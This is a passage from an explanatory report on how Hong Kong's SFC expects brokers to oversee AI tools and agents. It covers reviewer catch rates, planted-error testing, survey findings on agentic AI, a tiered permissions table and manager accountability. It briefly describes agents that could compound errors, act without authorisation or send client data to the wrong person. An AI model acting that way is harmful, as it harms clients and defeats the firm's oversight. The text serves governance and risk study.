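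According to MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI*, the firm that failed to verify incorrect information is at fault, not the model. Management therefore has to give reviewers enough time, access to the original documents and the authority to reject a draft. It also has to check how well the reviewers are doing, because the SFC expects firms to keep testing and monitoring high-risk models even when a person reviews the output.

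Suppose that 5% of the broker's 400 monthly drafts, or 20, contain a material error such as a wrong earnings figure. The reviewers catch 80% of these, so four reach clients. Analysts like the tool, and volume triples to 1,200 drafts. The error rate is still 5%, so 60 drafts contain a material error. But the same two reviewers now have ten minutes for each draft instead of thirty, and they catch only 60% of the errors. As a result, 24 notes with material errors reach clients, six times as many as before.

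| Monthly figure | At approval | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 400 | 1,200 |
| Review time per draft | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Errors caught | 16 | 36 |
| Errors caught per 100 drafts | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong notes reaching clients | 4 | 24 |

Management could easily misread these figures because neither measures how many errors the reviewers missed. It might conclude that the reviewers are doing well because the number of errors caught more than doubles, or that the model has improved because the number caught per 100 drafts falls.

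To find that out, someone independent could recheck a sample of notes after release. But only 1% of the released notes were wrong at the start and 2% later, so a sample of 50 would contain at most one error on average. A better method is to plant known errors in some drafts and make sure those drafts never reach clients. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors should find about 16 of 20. They would find 12 or fewer by chance only about 3% of the time, so a result that low should prompt an immediate look at their workload.

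Management should have stepped in before the catch rate fell. The approval covered 400 drafts a month, so any plan to produce more needed a new decision. At an 80% catch rate, one wrong note reaches clients for every 100 drafts. If the board will accept no more than five wrong notes reaching clients a month, volume can rise to 500 drafts, and exceeding that would require more reviewers or a better model. At a 60% catch rate, two get through for every 100 drafts, so the same limit allows only 250 drafts, fewer than the 400 already approved.

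Once the planted errors showed that reviewers were catching fewer mistakes, management should have immediately cut the volume or added reviewers, then traced and corrected the wrong notes. A client's complaint should have prompted the same response, but a broker that waits for complaints is relying on its clients to do the monitoring. The SFC expects accuracy to suit the use but has not set an acceptable error rate, and a board could reasonably decide that even four wrong research notes a month is too many.

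### Changes and withdrawal

A firm must revalidate a model after any material change to its design, assumptions, inputs, calculations or outputs. It should also review the model's performance after events such as a shift in market conditions or fine-tuning on a new dataset. The tripling of volume does not clearly fall under either rule, since the drafting tool stayed the same. The broker should treat it as a material change anyway, because it weakened the safeguard the approval depended on.

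Changes by vendors are easier to miss. A vendor may replace the underlying model without telling its customers, so the contract should require notice. The broker can also run the same test questions every month and compare the answers.

A tool's purpose can change too. Someone might add fund factsheets to the chatbot's documents so that it can answer more questions, and clients might then ask it which fund to buy. The addition means the firm needs a new risk rating and compliance assessment, and may need to notify the SFC.

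Linklaters notes that firms should be able to suspend a model, where appropriate, after a cyber intrusion. Suspension is also useful when quality falls. Management should decide in advance who may suspend a model, including when the head of research objects, and how the business will carry on without it. The broker would probably publish fewer notes and have staff write them without the model. When the broker retires a tool, it should end staff access and have the vendor return or delete its data. It should keep the validation and approval records in case a client later disputes a note.

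### The burden on small firms

Much of the cost of these steps does not fall with firm size. DigiconAsia lists the costs of training and hiring, extra safeguards for high-risk uses, validation, and checks on outside providers. Testing a drafting tool properly takes about as much work for five analysts as for five hundred, and a 60-person broker is unlikely to employ a data scientist. Even the large firms in the SFC's 2026 survey reported skills shortages. Lai (2026), discussing a recent HKMA paper in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, says smaller banks could also face challenges with model governance. Banks answer to a different regulator, but a small broker probably has fewer specialists than a small bank.

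The usual reply is that the duties scale with risk and that firms can choose which staff to involve. A&O Shearman reports that the industry welcomed this discretion. The broker's summariser might need only an entry in the inventory, a check of the vendor's terms and a quick test by a colleague. IQ-EQ explains that MAS accepts peer review for lower-risk AI and recommends independent validation for higher-risk uses. Singapore's guidance does not bind Hong Kong firms, but the same division would let the broker save its money for the drafting tool. In DigiconAsia's view, the SFC also softened its validation standard after industry feedback and now asks only for "adequate validation".

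This reply is convincing for the summariser but less so for the drafting tool. A wrong research note from a small broker can harm a client as much as one from a large broker. The broker may choose which staff to involve, but those staff must still be competent. If it cannot afford to validate the drafting tool and check its output, it can use the other two tools and leave the research to its analysts.

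## Judging whether oversight works as AI becomes more autonomous

A firm can have an inventory, an approved policy and a validation report for every model and still not know what its AI is doing, so boards and inspectors need a way to test the oversight itself. Kelvin Wong, the SFC's chairman, offered one at the Hong Kong Securities Association's fintech forum on 30 October 2026, when he said that finance needs "Accountable Intelligence" and that a firm can delegate functions but not responsibility, according to *香港证监会黄天祐：上半年香港全体券商盈利同比上升超五成 AI为重要推动力* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 智通财经.

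Wong set out three tests:

- **See:** the board and senior management know where the firm uses AI, what judgements the AI makes and what risks it may bring.
- **Control:** people keep real oversight of major decisions about clients' interests, investments, risk-taking and compliance.
- **Answer:** staff can question what the AI produces, and management can explain to the board, clients and regulators why the firm uses AI, how it manages the risks and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

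A speech creates no new duties, but these tests are close enough to the 2024 circular's first principle that a board could use them as an agenda. Wong did not specify what evidence would satisfy them, but the table lists some that might.

| Test | Question | Convincing evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Which AI tools did this department use last week? | Access logs and staff interviews that match the inventory | An inventory that nobody has compared with actual use |
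| See | Which decisions about clients does AI influence? | Directors and front-line staff give the same answer | A list of software products |
| Control | Could someone stop this tool today? | A recent drill, with the time it took | A policy that allows managers to stop it |
| Control | When did a manager last restrict a tool, and why? | A dated decision, and proof that access changed | Minutes that "note" a problem |
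| Answer | How did this output reach this client? | A trail from the output back to the person who approved the use | An organisation chart |
| Answer | When did an employee last reject the AI's work? | Real examples, and what the firm changed afterwards | Attendance records for a training course |

An inspector will usually learn more by starting from an event than from the firm's files, which can be consistent and still describe controls that staff abandoned months ago. An inspector who traces one client complaint back through the reviewer, the model and the approval will soon find any missing step. It also helps to ask a manager and their staff the same question, since an articulate manager can describe a control that no longer operates.

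If reviewers have rejected nothing in six months, the board should have someone plant known errors to find out whether they are still reading.

### What large firms told the SFC

The SFC published its first survey of AI use and readiness at large institutions on 2 November 2026. According to 智通财经's *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及 负责任的规模化发展仍具挑战* (2026), the survey covered 20 financial institutions and their 78 affiliated licensed corporations in Hong Kong, which responded in July and August.

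The survey focused particularly on agentic AI. According to 证券时报, the SFC uses this term for AI that can decide on and carry out steps towards a goal, including by using data or tools and, once authorised, acting on limited human instruction. Of the institutions surveyed, 30% already used agents in their business and another 25% were piloting them. The agents mainly retrieved information, drafted content, developed software and handled operational workflows, but some took part in transaction-related activities. Their autonomy and the amount of human involvement varied.

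AI of all kinds was spreading quickly. In the survey, 90% of the 20 institutions had connected AI tools to their internal systems, and 95% expected to deploy AI faster over the next 12 months. With so few institutions, one different answer would move either figure by five percentage points.

The 90% figure may matter most for oversight. If a model isn't connected to other systems, a wrong answer does no harm until a person acts on it. A connected model can draw on client records, and can change them if it has write access. The figure does not separate read-only access from write access, so a board should ask which its own tools have.

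Firms reported difficulties with technical integration, moving pilots into full operation, costs, uncertain business value, limited data and a shortage of skills. As their uses of AI multiplied, they also found it hard to extend their controls to every use and to keep accountability and human oversight clear. The difficulties with controls, accountability and oversight closely match Wong's tests, and large firms were reporting them before most had put agents into operation.

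The survey is much better evidence of adoption than of oversight. Firms answering their own regulator have a reason to present their controls favourably. Even an honest firm can report only the uses its management knows about, so a firm that fails the "see" test will understate its use of AI without realising it. "In use" could mean a coding assistant in one team or an agent that supports a whole trading desk. The percentages also don't measure how often agents make mistakes or whether human reviewers catch them. The answers came from large groups, so they reveal little about a small broker that buys the same products and has nobody to test them.

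In a broader study published the same month, the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, part of the Hong Kong Academy of Finance, found that 13% of the financial institutions it surveyed used agentic AI and another 56% planned to, according to 信報's *AI丨金融學院籲金融及教育界反思人才培訓*. The SFC's figure was more than twice as high, but the two results need not conflict. The SFC chose large groups with securities businesses, while the institute studies the whole financial services industry, so its sample probably included smaller firms and more banks and insurers. For example, if 30% of large firms and 10% of others used agents, a sample in which 15% of the firms were large would produce a figure of 13%.

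The categories also differ. The SFC counted pilots separately, while a firm with a pilot might have told the institute that it was only planning to use agents. The gap between 13% and 30% therefore doesn't show how fast agents are spreading. The institute's earlier work, the Hong Kong Academy of Finance's *Financial Services in the Era of Generative AI*, found that 75% of institutions had put generative AI to use or were piloting, designing or exploring it. In the new study, 90% used it or planned to, but the questions again differed slightly.

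When the institute asked institutions about the challenges of agentic AI, 49% cited accountability frameworks and 41% cited governance risk. The most common answers, at 54% each, were operational disruption and "explainability risk". Enoch Fung, who heads the academy, described explainability risk as staff being unable to explain what an AI tool has produced, which makes it hard for them to take responsibility for it. He also warned firms against treating risk management as a checklist.

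Technology providers, by contrast, were most concerned about the complexity of coordinating systems, which 63% cited, followed by integrating data and making systems work together, at 50% each. A firm that expects its vendor to have solved the accountability problem may find that the vendor has focused on other problems. Before buying an agent, the firm should ask to see the log of a completed task and check whether a manager could use it to reconstruct what happened.

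### Human review when an agent takes many steps

The 2024 circular requires a person to check high-risk output for factual accuracy. This works reasonably well for a research note, because the reviewer has one document to read. But an agent might search several databases, compare the results, write to another system and act on the reply before a person sees anything.

Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, told Hong Kong FinTech Week that it is impractical for people to review every intermediate step an AI agent takes, 智通财经 reported. In her view, agents change both the nature and the scale of risk because they can accumulate and magnify errors over many steps, act without authorisation and unintentionally disrupt other firms' operations.

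Suppose the 60-person broker buys an agent to investigate mismatches between its own trading records and those of its custodian, the bank that holds its clients' shares. In this invented example, the agent investigates 200 mismatches a day, taking 20 steps for each. If each step is right 99% of the time, and later steps do not correct earlier errors, about 18% of the investigations, or 36 a day, will contain an error.

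Checking all 4,000 steps at a minute each would take 67 hours a day, which would require more than eight full-time staff. Checking only the 200 results at the same speed would take a little over three hours. The broker would gain more by making the steps more reliable, since if each step were 99.9% accurate, only about four investigations a day would contain an error.

But a reviewer who looks only at results will miss some kinds of harm. The agent might resolve a mismatch correctly after sending a client's personal details to the wrong person. The broker can best prevent that by not giving the agent access to outside email.

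In November 2026 the SFC said that controls should be proportionate to an application's permissions and potential impact, and that it would not require human approval of every output or action. Leung suggested that firms could first give agents more autonomy in low-impact, reversible work such as back-office processes and monitoring. Investment advice, portfolio decisions and trading would need stricter safeguards according to their risk.

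| Permission | Example | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | List the mismatches and suggest causes | Recheck a sample each week |
| Make reversible changes | Correct the broker's own entries, up to a set value | Recheck a sample each day and reverse any errors |
| Commit the firm | Send the custodian a payment instruction | A person approves each instruction |
| Act for a client | Sell shares from a client's account | A person approves each sale and checks that it suits the client |

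Whether an action can be undone depends on timing as well as on the software. The broker can undo a wrong entry at noon, but if it sends client statements at 6 p.m., a check the next morning is too late to keep the error out of them.

The requirement for a human check on high-risk output still applies after the SFC's November remarks, since the SFC has not withdrawn the 2024 circular and Leung named investment advice among the uses that need stricter safeguards. If an agent takes 20 steps to choose a fund for a client, a person should still check the recommendation before the client sees it, but need not check each step.

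It is less clear how the circular's check for factual accuracy applies to an agent that acts instead of writing. An order to buy 10,000 shares can contain no factual errors, and so pass the check, but still be unsuitable for the client. The June 2026 circular on cybersecurity partly fills this gap by calling for a second person to approve high-impact actions, but its purpose is security rather than ensuring that those actions suit the client.

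### Whether a manager can answer for steps nobody reviewed

The firm's responsibility is fairly clear. Leung has said that the SFC would hold the licensed firm, not the AI, responsible for breaches of conduct, as Castagnone reported in *Hong Kong finance sector on the hook to deploy AI responsibly*. An individual manager's responsibility is less clear, because discipline generally depends on the manager's own conduct, including neglect.

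One argument for holding the manager responsible is that the head of a dealing desk must supervise it even though they don't listen to every call. Similarly, even if no one reviewed a particular step the agent took, someone decided to give it access to the payment system. Excusing managers for unreviewed steps would also give firms an incentive to review fewer of them.

A manager can also learn a lot about steps that nobody checked at the time. If the broker later rechecks 300 randomly chosen investigations from start to finish and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. A manager who never asked for such a sample could hardly claim that these errors were impossible to detect.

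The comparison with human staff is limited. A dealer can explain a strange trade and has a licence to lose, whereas an AI agent has no licence and its log may show what it did without a reliable reason. A fault can also recur in every task until someone notices, and it may come from a vendor's update that the manager did not know about.

Sampling is also poor at finding rare but serious errors. An error that occurs once in 5,000 investigations would affect the broker about once every 25 working days, yet a sample of 300 would miss it 94% of the time. Since the SFC has not specified how much checking is enough, a manager may learn that the checking was inadequate only after something has gone wrong.

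These objections are strong against punishing a manager for every error an agent makes, but much weaker against holding the manager responsible for deciding to leave steps unreviewed. If the broker's agent makes one wrong entry despite sensible limits and regular sampling, the manager has a good defence. If the manager let the agent send payments of any size and nobody looked at the log for three months, leaving the agent without a reviewer is itself the manager's failure.

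This reasoning holds only if the manager had the power to narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off, and had a usable record of what it did. If the manager lacked that power, the firm has named the wrong person. A manager who has no such record should refuse to approve the agent for anything important. Rare but serious errors require hard limits, such as a cap on the value of each payment, because no practical amount of sampling will reliably find them.

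### The sandbox trials and the guidance to come

One of the four priorities the SFC announced with the survey is to re-examine how human accountability and oversight should operate in increasingly autonomous workflows. Eric Yip of the SFC also asked how investor protection should change when firms use AI in sales, account opening and advice, according to Now財經台's *【證監調查】30%機構已用代理型AI 95%料未來1年加快應用*.

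Leung said the SFC would provide further practical, principles-based guidance on agents and more autonomous uses as circumstances require. She warned that advanced models and agents may develop faster than regulators can assess them and set standards in the usual way. That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, which could soon be out of date. But principles alone would leave managers unsure how much checking is enough, so worked examples of acceptable sampling and permissions would help more than another statement that people must remain accountable.

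The guidance will draw on the survey and on trials in GenA.I. Sandbox++, a scheme in which firms test AI under regulators' supervision. The HKMA had already run two rounds of an earlier sandbox for banks, launched in August 2024 and April 2025, according to a speech published by the Hong Kong government (2026). The expanded version involves all four of the city's financial regulators and focuses on agents. In August 2026, the regulators selected 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners to test 36 uses in areas such as risk management, fraud prevention and customer experience (Cheng, 2026, *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*).

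The trials could provide direct observation of agents at work, which the survey lacks. They would be most useful if the regulators published how often agents failed, which human checks caught the failures and how much those checks cost. Even then, firms that volunteer for a trial and have a technology partner are likely to manage better than a small broker on its own.

The SFC does not appear to have issued the guidance by late November 2026. Lai reported on 25 November that the industry had welcomed a new HKMA paper, but HKMA papers do not set the standard for licensed corporations. For now, a firm should record why it considers the human checks sufficient when it gives an agent new permissions, because the manager responsible may have to defend that decision to the SFC after the regulator has defined what counts as sufficient.
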